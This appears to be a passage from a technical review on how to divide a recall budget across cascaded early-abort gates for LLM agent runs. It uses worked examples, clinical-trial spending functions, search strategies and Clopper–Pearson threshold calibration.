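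Suppose instead that the whole budget starts at B. B's last 20 lost successes raise its catch from 330 to 380, which saves (50 + 20) × 6 = 420 units, or 21 each. Moving those 20 to A would save 180 × 9 = 1,620 units there, but A would then stop 100 failures that B would have caught, which reduces B's savings by 600 units. The net gain is 1,020 units, or 51 for each lost success. The derivative for an early gate has to include this effect on later gates, because a failure caught at A saves 9 units if B would have missed it but only 3 if B would have caught it.

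These figures are averages over blocks of 20 or 30 successes. They show that the cascade beats both single gates, but not that 20 and 30 is the best split. The best split depends on the gain from the next success at each gate.

The rule also assumes diminishing returns. If a gate's curve is steep, then flat, then steep again, an operator who stops at the first balance may miss a better split further on. Pang, Cao and Li (2015), in *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning*, use a version of this rule to set the thresholds of a face detector. They repeatedly adjust the stage that saves the most computation per face lost, and they say that this method is not guaranteed to reach the overall optimum.

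### Why the gates have to be set together

Adding B changes the best setting for A. When A is the only gate, its best setting uses the whole budget of 50 lost successes. Once B is available, moving the last 30 of those to B catches more failures. An operator who tuned A first and kept that setting would have no budget left for B.

Pang and colleagues measured a similar effect when they varied how much work each stage of a face detector does. Their one-stage cascade worked best with 48 simple tests in that stage and used an average of 74.42 units of computation, where a unit is roughly one test. Keeping those 48 tests and adding the best second stage reduced the average to 52.87. When they chose both stages together, the first shrank to 17 tests and the average fell to 37.83. With eight stages, the average was 52.14 when they chose the stages one at a time and 18.99 when they chose them together.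 These are same-evidence cascades, so the figures can't be applied to agents, but in both settings an early stage can do less once a later one exists.

Other work on face detection had reached similar conclusions. Luo (2005), in *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers*, adjusted all the thresholds of Viola and Jones's detector jointly and reports a large improvement from one of his two algorithms. Brubaker, Mullin and Rehg (2006), in *Towards Optimal Training of Cascaded Detectors*, objected to the common practice of giving every stage the same target, because it prevents trade-offs between stages. One stage may be able to reject many more non-faces while losing only slightly more faces, which would allow a later stage to be more lenient.

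Each added gate helps less than the one before. When Pang and colleagues increased the number of jointly chosen stages from one to five, the cost fell from 74.42 to 37.83, 26.67, 22.70 and then 22.06. In the agent example, 110 failures get past both gates. A third gate, placed when each run has 3 units left, could save at most 330 units by stopping them, or 3.3% of the total, and it would normally have to use some of the lost successes allotted to A or B.

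### When the early gate is already strong

In a variant of the example, A recognises most failures. It catches 480 failures when allowed to lose 50 successes, and 440 when allowed to lose 20. If B is allowed to lose the other 30 successes, it catches 40 more failures, so the two gates together catch 480, the same as A alone.

A alone saves 530 × 9 = 4,770 units, or 47.7%. The cascade saves 460 × 9 + 70 × 6 = 4,560 units, or 45.6%. Counting only failing runs, A alone saves 43.2% and the cascade saves 42.0%, so A alone saves more by either measure. Both policies stop 480 failing runs and 50 that would have succeeded, but the cascade stops 70 of these 530 runs three units later.

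B can't make up the difference here, however good its detector is, because too few failures are left for it to catch. Only 60 remain after A has lost its 20 successes. Even if B caught all 60 while losing its 30 successes, the cascade would save 46.8%, still less than A alone.

A smaller share for B might still be worthwhile. Using one gate is best only when its last lost success saves more than the first one would at any other gate. A's last 30 lost successes save 21 units each on average. If A uses all 50, 20 failures remain, and B would have to catch at least four of them with its first lost success to save more than 21 units (4 × 6 = 24). If B can do that, a split such as 49 and 1 beats A alone. B would also be worth using if it could catch some of the 20 without losing any successes, because that would use none of the budget.

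A single gate is a cascade in which the other gates are closed, and Ruan and colleagues define their single-gate baseline this way. An operator who could choose any split, and knew the true savings of each, could therefore always match or beat the best single gate. "Two gates cannot beat one" means that the best split closes one of them.

The operator estimates the savings from a limited number of recorded runs, so a wider search is more likely to pick a split that looked good by luck. Ruan and colleagues' search covers 46,656 combinations of settings for six gates, and only 30 of those open exactly one gate. They add a safety margin to the recall target partly for this reason. Brubaker and colleagues found that uncertainty also builds up across stages. Even with 1,000 faces and 1,000 non-faces to test each stage, the predicted performance of a 20-stage cascade varied widely. Their method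 plans fewer stages when it predicts that fewer will do better. Vasconcelos and Saberian (2010), in *Boosting Classifier Cascades*, also let the optimisation set the number of stages, by weighing classification errors against computation.

### When the early gate is blind

Now suppose that B has its original performance but A can't tell failing runs from successful ones. A stops one failing run for every successful run it stops. If it uses the whole budget, it stops 50 of each and "saves" 100 × 9 = 900 units, or 9.0%, the same as an operator would save by stopping a tenth of all runs at random. Counting only the failing runs, the saving is 4.5%.

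B alone still saves 25.8%. A cascade that loses 20 successes at A and 30 at B saves slightly less, about 24.4%. A stops 40 runs at random and saves 360 units, but this removes 4% of the failures, so B catches about 317 of them instead of 330. Each success lost at A saves at most 18 units, while B's last 20 lost successes save 21 each. The best split therefore allows no lost successes at A, which makes the cascade the same as B alone.

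A late signal therefore does not by itself favour a cascade. If nothing useful is visible before round 4, a single gate can also wait until round 4. Ruan and colleagues write that their cascade's advantage over one gate is largest where the signal matures late, because one gate has to commit to a single round while a cascade can save its budget for later. But their search also chose the single gate's round. In WebShop with Llama-3.2-3B, the probe was near chance until after round 2, and the single gate could have skipped those rounds, so something else must explain the cascade's lead there. Perhaps different failures became recognisable at different rounds from the third to the sixth, or the way the researchers set thresholds favoured several gates.

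### When runs mature at different times

A cascade does better than a single gate when some failures are recognisable at A and others only at B. In the original example, A catches 160 failures while flagging few successes, but another 230 need more evidence. A single gate at A misses most of the 230, and a single gate at B catches the 160 three units later than A would.

Two gates can beat one even when the failures don't fall into two distinct kinds. If all runs are alike but the evidence is noisy, some failing runs will look very bad at A by chance, and others will look ordinary until B. Stopping the clear cases at A and waiting until B to judge the rest works for the same reason, as long as A's highest scores are reliable.

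Task difficulty can produce such a mixture if A detects hopeless tasks and B detects runs that have gone wrong on other tasks. The evidence for this combination is mixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a growing signal within tasks for the Llama coding agents but not for Qwen3-Coder-480B. An operator with an agent like Qwen3-Coder-480B could put a difficulty gate at the start or skip the hardest tasks. A later gate using similar features would add little in the first 20 turns.

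### When the operator doesn't know the right round

A cascade can also be a hedge. Suppose the operator can't tell whether A will be strong or blind in a new environment, and thinks each is equally likely. Suppose also that when A is strong, B alone would catch 490 failures and lose 50 successes. The policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Saved if A is strong | Saved if A is blind | Average |
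|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 47.7% | 9.0% | 28.4% |
| B alone | 32.4% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| A loses 20, B loses 30 | 45.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |

The cascade has the best average across the two environments, by almost six percentage points. It does slightly worse than the best policy in each environment, but it avoids the large loss from choosing the wrong gate.

An operator who knew which environment applied could save more than the fixed cascade does, 36.8% on average, by using A alone when A was strong and B alone when A was blind. The operator can often tell which environment applies from the recorded runs needed to set the thresholds, because those runs also show how many failures each gate catches. Hedging is most useful when there are few recorded runs, or when the agent or its tasks may change after the operator sets the gates. It also helps when one system receives both kinds of task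 and the operator can't separate them beforehand, which is again a case of runs that mature at different times.

A futility analysis is a comparable gate in clinical trials. It stops a trial that is unlikely to show that a treatment works. A false abort stops a trial of an effective treatment, so the risk of false aborts reduces the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes a simple rule by Wieand and colleagues that checks the data once, when half of the required deaths have occurred, and loses very little power because there is no second look. The same review describes a proposal by Freidlin and colleagues to start monitoring only when a result in the wrong direction would be enough to rule out the benefit that the trial was designed to find, because an earlier gate could not justify a stop.

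Evidence in such a trial grows with the number of deaths, so its designers can plan when there will be enough. A single well-timed look is therefore more attractive in a trial than for an agent whose failures may show at round 1 or round 6. Even in trials, the date and the threshold depend on each other. *On the Optimal Timing of Futility Interim Analyses* chooses them jointly, for one look or several, and compares the average number of patients under different tolerated losses of power.

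### Complement, replacement and redundancy

These cases give three possible relations between an early gate and a late one, for a given recall budget:

- The late gate **complements** the early one if the best split opens both. In the original example, A and B together save 31.8%, more than either can save alone.
- The late gate **replaces** the early one if the best split spends everything at the late gate. This happens when A is blind.
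- The late gate is **redundant** if the best split spends everything at the early gate. When A is strong, B is redundant unless its first lost success buys more than A's last.

A redundant gate can be a good detector. In the environment where A is strong, B would catch 490 of the 500 failures by itself, more than A does, but it is redundant because it finds nearly all the same runs three units later. A gate can also be replaced even if it detects some failures. A weak A should stay closed if the first success lost there brings less benefit than the last success lost at B.

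The operator can't tell these relations apart using the detector's AUC at B's round, calculated over all runs. The operator has to apply A's threshold to recorded runs, remove the runs it stops, and count how many of the remaining failures B catches for each further success it loses. Multiplying that ratio by the remaining compute then shows how much compute B's share of the budget saves.

A second signal may add little even if it predicts failure fairly well by itself, as results from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on LiveClawBench show. A predictor that used only the outcomes of the same agent's other attempts at a task had a pooled AUC of 0.894. Features of the current run had an AUC of 0.726 by themselves. Combining the two raised the AUC only to 0.923, even though the features covered the complete run, which no gate could have seen in time to stop it. A late gate built on those features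 might well be redundant behind an early gate that used the task's history. But the small increase in pooled AUC doesn't prove this, because the run features had an AUC of 0.587 within a task, which is weak but above chance.

Whether B adds anything to A can depend on the budget. If the operator allows only a few lost successes, the best allocation may use them all at A to catch its clearest failures, leaving B unused. With a larger budget, A reaches the flat part of its curve, where each further lost success catches few additional failures, and the first success lost at B catches more. A gate that is redundant at a recall target of 97% may therefore be a useful complement at 90%.

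## How to divide the budget between early and late gates

At the best division of the recall budget, the last success lost at each open gate saves the same amount of compute. To apply this directly, an operator would need to know how much compute each gate saves at every threshold and how it changes the savings at later gates. Simpler rules either fix the division in advance or use recorded runs to search for a good one.

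### Equal shares

If six gates divide a recall budget of 10% equally, each can stop up to 1.67% of would-be successes. The operator can set each threshold separately, without knowing whether the gates make the same mistakes, because the share of successes that at least one gate would stop can't exceed the sum of the shares that each would stop alone (the union bound). That sum is at most 10%, so success recall is at least 90%.

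Recall may be much higher, because the gates' losses add up in full only if no two gates would stop the same success. Six gates that each keep 98.33% of successes jointly keep between 90% and 98.33%. Probes at neighbouring rounds read the same agent working on the same task, so they probably give high failure scores to many of the same runs. If all six gates would stop the same successes, the cascade would lose only 1.67% of all successes and leave five sixths of the budget unused.

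Even without overlap, dividing the budget equally can work badly. A gate that can't yet recognise failures gets as much of it as one that can, and the division doesn't account for how much compute remains at each gate.

### How clinical trials divide an error budget

Clinical trials face a similar problem when researchers analyse the results several times before the end. The usual worry is a false positive, where two equally good treatments appear to differ by chance. Researchers often call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments are equally good, is below 0.05. A single test at that level has a 5% chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that five tests during one trial raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%.

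The union bound caps that chance at 25%, and five independent analyses would give 23%. The true figure is lower because each analysis includes all the earlier patients, so their errors tend to coincide. Dividing the 5% equally would require a p-value below 0.01 at each of the five analyses. Pocock's method accounts for the overlap and allows 0.0158 at each, for the same total of 5%.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare this with two other common methods. Peto's uses a very strict threshold until the final look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts even stricter and relaxes gradually. These are the p-values below which a trial with five evenly spaced looks would stop or, at the last look, declare a difference:

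| Look | Share of data collected | Equal shares | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.010 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.010 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.010 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.010 | 0.0158 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

The choice of method can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock applies his thresholds to a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.039. That misses Pocock's threshold, so he calls the result interesting but inconclusive. The same result would have passed the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.041. Pocock's threshold is stricter at the end because his method gives a trial a better chance of stopping early.

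Pocock's equal thresholds use different amounts of error at each look. The first look uses 1.58 of the 5 percentage points, almost a third. Later looks use less, because some of the trials that would give a false positive there have already stopped because of an earlier one.

Lan and DeMets made the division explicit with a spending function, which sets how much of the total error a trial may have used by the time a fraction *t* of its data has arrived. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes functions that approximate both methods. For a total error of *α*, the Pocock-type function is

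*α*(*t*) = *α* ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*),

and the O'Brien–Fleming-type function is

*α*(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> / √*t*)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> is 1.96 when *α* is 5%. When 40% of the data has arrived, the Pocock-type function has spent 52% of the budget and the O'Brien–Fleming-type function 4%. Researchers don't have to fix the exact times of the looks. If an analysis planned for the halfway point happens at 53%, the function gives the amount available then.

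### Spending a recall budget

Beta-spending is a closer match for gates because a gate never declares a run successful, which makes false positives the wrong error to budget. It applies the same method to futility stops, dividing *β* among the looks. *β* is the chance that a trial of an effective treatment fails to show that the treatment works, including by stopping too early. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* explains that statisticians set each threshold using the probability that a trial makes this error for the first time at that look. In a cascade, the corresponding quantity is the share of successes that a gate is the first to stop.

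An operator could apply this to recorded runs. Suppose the runs include 500 successes, the budget allows 50 of them to be stopped, and there are five evenly spaced gates. Under the Pocock-type function, the gates would stop 15, 11, 9, 8 and 7 successes. The operator would lower the threshold at the first gate until it stopped 15 successes, remove every run it stopped, then lower the second threshold until that gate stopped 11 of the remaining successes, and so on. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, the numbers would be 0, 5, 12, 16 and 17.

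The early-heavy division suits the Qwen agents in TextCraft, whose failures are fairly recognisable after one round. The late-heavy division suits Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, where the probe is near chance at first. But the late-heavy function uses a larger share of the budget early when the total budget is larger. By the halfway point, it has used 6% of a 2.5% error budget, a common size for false positives, but 20% of a 10% recall budget.

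Another family of spending functions has a single adjustable number, *γ*:

*β*(*t*) = *β* (1 − *e*<sup>−*γt*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−*γ*</sup>).

*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* compares settings of *γ* for a trial with four looks and a *β* of 15%. With *γ* = −4, only 3% of the budget is available at the first look, and the trial stops there only if the treatment appears clearly harmful. With *γ* = 2, 46% is available, and the trial can stop even if the results slightly favour the treatment. The more aggressive design needs about 34% more patients to keep the same overall chance of detecting a real effect.

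For a cascade, an operator could try a range of values for *γ* on recorded runs and keep the one that saves the most compute. Having so few candidates lowers the risk of choosing one that did well by luck. But the function is smooth, so it can't close one gate in the middle and leave its neighbours open.

The LUME-Lung 2 cancer trial shows how much depends on an early threshold. The trial, which tested the drug nintedanib, stopped enrolling patients after 346 of the 713 planned events because the estimated chance of a significant result was 10% if the trend so far continued, below the trial's limit of 20%. The researchers kept collecting data on the enrolled patients, and the final analysis found a significant benefit (p = 0.0435), so the early stop was equivalent to a false abort. If they had assumed the effect they originally expected, the estimated chance of success at the early look would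 have been 62%.

That trial's rule is also much riskier when researchers apply it repeatedly. In a trial with a 10% chance of missing a real effect, checking the current trend against a 20% limit at seven early looks would raise that chance to about 40%. It is similarly unsafe for an operator to copy a threshold tested at one gate to all the others.

In the other example, *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a myeloma trial, applying both kinds of spending function to the same data. At the second look, the Pocock-type design would have stopped for futility, while the O'Brien–Fleming-type design would have continued. The estimated hazard ratios at that look were almost identical, at 0.88 and 0.87.

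### Where the trial methods stop working

A trial's designers can calculate thresholds before they have any patients because they know roughly how results at different interim looks are related. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) explain in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* that the methods for doing this usually assume the test statistics are jointly normal with a known correlation. An agent's failure scores don't meet any similar assumption. A cascade may use a different probe at every round, and its designers can only use recorded runs to measure how often two probes would stop the same successful run.

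The fraction *t* is also hard to define for an agent. A trial's planners know how many patients or events they need, whereas an agent may finish after two rounds or twenty. Evidence about a run does not necessarily grow steadily. The WebShop probe for Qwen3-1.7B improved sharply between rounds 1 and 3, while the probe for maths problems got worse as the model wrote more.

In a clinical trial, *β* is defined for a treatment with one specified effect, whereas success recall is an average over many different tasks. A cascade can therefore meet a 90% recall target even if nearly all of its false aborts fall on a few hard tasks. Trial boards can also overrule a futility threshold when they have other reasons to continue, but an automatic gate applies its threshold every time.

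### Searching all the divisions

Ruan and colleagues let recorded runs determine the division. For each agent and environment they had 800 runs, which they split by task, with 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for comparing divisions and 60% for the final test. Their search has five steps:

1. Assign each of the six gates a setting, which is the share of the successes reaching it that it must keep. The options are 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, so there are 6<sup>6</sup> = 46,656 combinations.
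2. For each combination, use the first group of runs to turn the six settings into thresholds.
3. Replay the second group through the gates, and record how many tokens the stops save and what share of the successes pass every gate.
4. Discard every combination whose success recall is below the target plus a safety margin.
5. Choose the remaining combination that saves the most tokens. If none remains, stop no runs at all.

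The replay accounts for overlap, so the gates' separate losses can add up to more than the budget, as long as the whole cascade meets the target. The search also takes the remaining compute into account, unlike equal shares and spending functions. But it assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

A setting of 100% closes a gate. Too little data can also close one, because Ruan and colleagues require 95% confidence that a gate keeps its target share of successes. A gate that stops none of *n* recorded successes can meet a target of at most 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> with that confidence. A 98% setting therefore needs at least 149 successes still running at that round, and a 99% setting needs 299. The group for setting thresholds had 160 runs, including the failures, so the 99% setting always closed the gate and the 98% setting almost certainly did too. In practice, each gate had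 four different options rather than six, which leaves 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 different cascades.

Ruan and colleagues also tested an equal division, with the same setting at every gate. At the 90% target, it saved at most 8.3% of tokens in TextCraft and nothing in WebShop, whereas the searched cascades saved between 24.7% and 60.2%. At the 95% target, it saved nothing anywhere. Dividing a 10% budget equally among six gates would require setting each gate to about 98.3%, which the sample was too small to support. The equal rule could therefore only set every gate to 95% or looser, or close them all. The small sample probably explains part of its poor results.

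A small sample also makes the search more likely to pick a division that looked good by luck. If the comparison group has about 114 successes, each one changes the measured recall by almost a percentage point. In one of 20 random splits of the TextCraft data, with a recall target of 97%, the chosen cascade kept every success in the comparison group but only 95.7% of them in the final test.

### Why the search becomes expensive

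With *m* settings per gate and *K* gates, there are *m<sup>K</sup>* combinations. A full search over six gates takes about 7.5 million replays, which is manageable because each replay only compares a run's stored scores with thresholds and doesn't run the agent. Ten gates would have about 60 million combinations. A coding monitor that checks every three steps from step 5 to step 98 has 32 gates and would have about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> combinations.

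Ruan and colleagues mention greedy, coordinate and beam search as alternatives but don't test them. A greedy search starts with every gate closed. At each step, it loosens the gate that would save the most extra compute per extra lost success, and it stops when the budget runs out. With six gates and six settings, this takes at most 180 replays of the recorded runs. In the earlier example with gates A and B, it would find the 20–30 split. It would loosen A first, because A's first 20 lost successes save 81 units each. It would then loosen B, whose 30 lost successes save 52 units each, compared with 24 for A's next 30. Its weakness is that it never goes back to tighten a gate, even if a later choice has made that gate's losses a poor use of the budget.

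Coordinate search changes one gate at a time, so it can get stuck when the budget is full. If A starts with all 50 lost successes, opening B would exceed the budget, while tightening A alone would reduce the saving. The search would reject both moves and stay at 23.4%, although the split between the gates saves 31.8%. To avoid this, it has to be able to tighten one gate and loosen another in the same move. A beam search reduces this risk by keeping several promising partial divisions instead of one, but it requires more replays.

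Backward induction starts from the last gate and works towards the first. The operator puts a price *λ* on each lost success, measured in units of compute. At gate *r*, let *s* be the run's score, *p<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) its probability of success and *R<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) the compute it is expected to use from there on. The value of the best decision is then

*V<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) = max{ *R<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) − *λ p<sub>r</sub>*(*s*), E[*V*<sub>*r*+1</sub> | *s*] },

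where the first term is the value of stopping now and the second is the expected value of waiting for the next gate. After the last gate, or if the run finishes before the next one, the value of waiting is zero.

Suppose that *λ* is 20 units. At the last gate, with 6 units remaining, the operator should stop a run if its probability of success is below 0.3, because 20 × 0.3 = 6. At an earlier gate with 9 units remaining, stopping has positive value if that probability is below 0.45. But waiting may be worth more if the next gate will have much better evidence, so the early threshold should often be lower than 0.45. The operator repeats the calculation with different values of *λ* until success recall meets the target. For each value, the computation grows in proportion to the number of gates.

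This method needs accurate probabilities of success and a good model of how scores change between rounds. An error at a late gate affects the thresholds at all the earlier ones. Baidya and colleagues compared FIRMBOUND, a system that sets thresholds by backward induction, with a single tuned threshold for all gates, using the same failure predictor for both. They measured hypervolume, which is higher when alerts are both accurate and early over a range of settings. The single threshold scored higher on all five datasets, with 0.887 against 0.869 on ALFWorld and 0.511 against 0.410 on a set of appointment-booking dialogues.

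The comparison doesn't measure compute saved at a fixed recall, so we can't tell from it which method is better for a cascade. It does show that a more flexible rule can perform worse than a simple one when the operator has to estimate the rule from data. A policy that Baidya and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning beat the single threshold on every dataset, but it also used information beyond the current failure score.

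### When checks are expensive

The calculations so far assume that checks use no compute. If each check uses *k* units, the operator has to subtract *k* from the savings for every run that reaches an open gate. In the example with 1,000 runs, B alone makes 1,000 checks. The cascade makes 1,000 at A and 820 at B, since A has already stopped 180 runs. It saves 600 units more than B alone but makes 820 more checks, so it is better only if a check uses less than about 0.73 units, or 7% of a full run. Between 0.73 and 2.58 units, B should be the only gate. Above 2.58 units, B's checks use more compute than they save, so the operator should not check at all.

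It may seem sensible to compromise by checking only some of the runs at an expensive gate. Factory inspection offers a simple model of this choice. Suppose that inspecting an item costs *k*, a share *p* of items are defective, and each defect that inspection catches avoids a loss of *L*. If the factory inspects a random share *q* of the items, its gain per item is

*q*(*pL* − *k*).

The gain is proportional to *q*, so the factory should inspect everything if *pL* is greater than *k* and nothing if it is smaller. This assumes that inspection finds every defect and never rejects a good item, that each inspection costs the same, that there are enough inspectors, and that one item's result gives no information about the others.

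This rule does not hold for a gate with a recall budget, because such a gate rejects some good runs. Runs that skip the check can't be falsely aborted, so the operator can use a looser threshold on the others. Suppose B may lose 50 successes. If it checks only a random half of the runs, it can stop 50 of the 250 successes it checks, instead of 50 of 500. If this lets it catch 220 of the 250 failures, stopping them would save 1,320 units and take 500 checks. Checking every run would save 2,280 units on failures but take 1,000 checks. If each check uses 2.1 units, the net saving is 270 units for checking half the runs and 180 for checking all of them.

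### A cheap monitor that refers doubtful cases

It is better to let a cheap monitor choose which runs get the expensive check. Baidya and colleagues estimate that a monitor using GPT-5.2 costs $0.01 to $0.03 per decision and takes about 3 to 4 seconds. Their own monitor costs $0.0000075 to $0.000025 per decision and takes 34 to 112 milliseconds. On ALFWorld, if the small monitor referred 5% of its decisions to GPT-5.2, the average cost per decision would be about $0.0015, compared with $0.03 for using GPT-5.2 every time. Referrals would account for nearly all of that $0.0015, so the share of decisions referred affects the average cost far more than the price of the small monitor does.

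Referring a case to the expensive monitor is worthwhile only if that monitor corrects enough of the cheap one's mistakes. Baidya and colleagues compared their small system with the best of three large models on each dataset, but did not combine them. The large model was more accurate on ALFWorld (0.966 against 0.943), while the small system was more accurate on the appointment-booking dialogues (0.808 against 0.727). These figures cover all cases, so they don't show which would do better on the doubtful ones.

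A judge can save little money when the runs it monitors are cheap. In the coding experiment by Liang and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 Sol judge cost more than the runs themselves, so even a perfect judge would have lost money by checking everything. If a small monitor had referred only a tenth of the checks to the judge, at an average cost per check, the judge would have needed to save about 12% of the runs' cost to cover its own.

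Referral also changes how the operator can use the recall budget. In one design, a low-compute monitor refers the runs it flags to a high-compute monitor, and the gate stops a run only if both flag it. If the first monitor flags 20% of successful runs and the second clears three quarters of those, the gate loses only 5% of successes. The first monitor can then use a looser threshold than it could safely use alone, which lets it flag more of the failing runs. The gate stops those runs only if the second monitor flags them too, so the operator has to choose both thresholds together.

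There is also an initial cost, because the operator needs completed runs to train the detector and set its thresholds. Ruan and colleagues give a formula for the number of later runs after which a monitor has paid for itself:

*N* = *C*<sub>data</sub> / (*s* *C̄* − *C*<sub>mon</sub>),

where *C*<sub>data</sub> is the initial cost, *C̄* the average cost of a run without gates, *s* the share of that cost that the gates save, and *C*<sub>mon</sub> the cost of monitoring one run. Suppose that the initial work costs as much as 800 runs, the gates save 30% and monitoring costs 2% of a run. The operator then breaks even after 800 / 0.28, or about 2,860 runs. If the gates save only 5%, it takes about 26,700, and the agent or its tasks may well have changed by then.

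## Setting the thresholds and guaranteeing the result

The operator has to turn a setting such as "keep 85% of successes" into a failure-score threshold for stopping runs, using a limited number of recorded successes. A gate that stops exactly 15% of those could easily stop 20% of future ones, so the threshold has to stop fewer than 15% of the recorded successes to allow for sampling error.

### From a setting to a threshold

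Ruan and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard way to say how low a true rate could be, given a count. Suppose that a gate keeps *k* of *n* recorded successes. The bound is the true rate *p* at which a gate would do at least this well only 5% of the time:

Σ<sub>*j*=*k*…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *p<sup>j</sup>* (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = 0.05.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *n*. The solution is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution, Beta<sup>−1</sup>(0.05; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1). The gate uses the lowest threshold at which this bound is at least the setting.

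With 50 successes and a setting of 85%, a gate that truly keeps 85% would lose three or fewer successes with probability 4.6%, and four or fewer with probability 11.2%. The gate may therefore lose at most three (the bound is 85.2%). The operator sorts the 50 failure scores and sets the threshold at the fourth highest, so that the gate stops only the three runs above it. The guarantee still holds when the threshold is chosen on the same 50 runs, because the number of permitted losses depends only on *n* and the setting, not on the scores.

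The same calculation gives these permitted losses for other settings and sample sizes:

| Recorded successes at the gate | Keep 85% | Keep 90% | Keep 95% | Keep 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | closed | closed | closed |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | closed | closed |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | closed | closed |
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 1 | closed |
| 150 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest successes that open the gate | 19 | 29 | 59 | 149 |

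A gate with a zero can still stop failing runs, as long as they score higher than every recorded success.

The bound is very cautious when there are few successes. At a setting of 85%, the gate may lose 6% of 50 successes, 8% of 100 and 10% of 150, so it usually keeps much more than its setting suggests. This caution also limits a policy with only one gate, which matters when comparing it with a cascade. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, so a fifth of the tasks would contain about 21 successes. That is enough to open a gate at 85%, though the gate may then lose none of them, and too few for any stricter setting.

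The guarantees for six such gates don't combine into a useful guarantee for the whole run. Each gate has up to a 5% chance of missing its recall target, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 30%. Even if all six gates meet a recall target of 85%, the union bound guarantees only that the cascade keeps at least 10% of successes, so the operator has to check the recall of the complete cascade separately.

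### A less cautious threshold

The conformal quantile is a simpler rule. It sorts the *n* success scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)*t*⌉, where *t* is the setting and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 successes and a setting of 95%, the threshold is the 96th score, so the gate stops four recorded successes, whereas Clopper–Pearson would let it stop one.

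The two rules give different guarantees. The quantile rule keeps 95% of successes on average across calibration samples, but an operator has only one sample. With 100 independent successes, there is a 44% chance that the resulting gate's true retention rate is below 95%. The Clopper–Pearson rule limits that chance to 5%.

Ruan and colleagues compared the rules in TextCraft with a single gate at round 1, a target of 95% and 20 random splits of the data. The quantile gate saved more compute, but its average recall missed the target for two of the three models:

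| Model | Recall, Clopper–Pearson | Recall, quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.6% | 94.0% |

Other monitors apply a quantile to the whole run instead of to each gate. Liang and colleagues took the highest failure score across all checks in each of 90 successful runs, and set one threshold that would stop at most four of those runs, for a nominal loss of 5%. With 90 successes and a 95% setting, Clopper–Pearson would permit no losses. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to robot policies, with a threshold that changes over time. A new successful run stays below this threshold at every step with the chosen probability if the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

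Both methods control the total loss directly, so the operator doesn't need to know how the gates' mistakes overlap. But they don't determine how to divide that loss between early and late gates. An operator who chooses the division by trying many threshold shapes and keeping the best one is again searching over thresholds.

### Why the chosen cascade looks too good

Suppose a cascade truly keeps 93% of successes. On a validation group of 114 successes, it has a 3.8% chance of losing three or fewer, which would make it appear to keep at least 97%. Among 1,000 such cascades, an average of 38 would pass. The search then picks the passing candidate that saves the most compute. Stopping more runs saves more compute but tends to lose more successes, so candidates that pass by luck have an advantage over the truly safe ones.

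This is why Ruan and colleagues add a safety margin to the target. For a target of 95% and a margin of 0.02, a cascade has to keep at least 97% of the validation successes. They tested margins on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, at eight targets from 90% to 97%, and counted how many of 20 splits ended below the target on the test runs. Five of the eight targets are shown here:

| Target | No margin | Margin 0.01 | Margin 0.02 |
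|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 93% | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 96% | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 97% | 10 | 8 | 3 |

Across all eight targets, 43% of the selected cascades fell short of the target recall without a margin, 28% with a margin of 0.01, and 12.5% with a margin of 0.02. Average recall without a margin was close to the target, so a large bias was not the usual cause. A search that meets the target on average will still fall below it in many splits.

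The margin of 0.02 is about one standard error of a recall of 95% measured on 114 successes (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 114) ≈ 0.020). An estimate falls short by more than one standard error about 16% of the time, which is roughly the rate observed. The margin reduces savings by about one percentage point at the 90% target and about ten at the 95% target.

The remaining failures can't be predicted from validation results. In a related test at the 97% target, every cascade that fell short had kept at least 99.1% of its validation successes. Simpler detectors may help a little. The probe on activations alone met the target in 17 of 20 splits, compared with 16 for a version with added behavioural features, but a difference of one split is too small to be conclusive.

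### Certification on fresh runs

A stronger guarantee requires data that was not used in the search. The operator freezes the chosen cascade, replays it on new completed runs and computes one Clopper–Pearson bound for the share of successful runs that pass every gate. If the bound is below the target, the cascade stops no runs. The bound is valid whether the search considered ten candidates or 46,656, because only the chosen cascade is tested on the new data. Ruan and colleagues offer this as an optional step; their main results rely on the margin.

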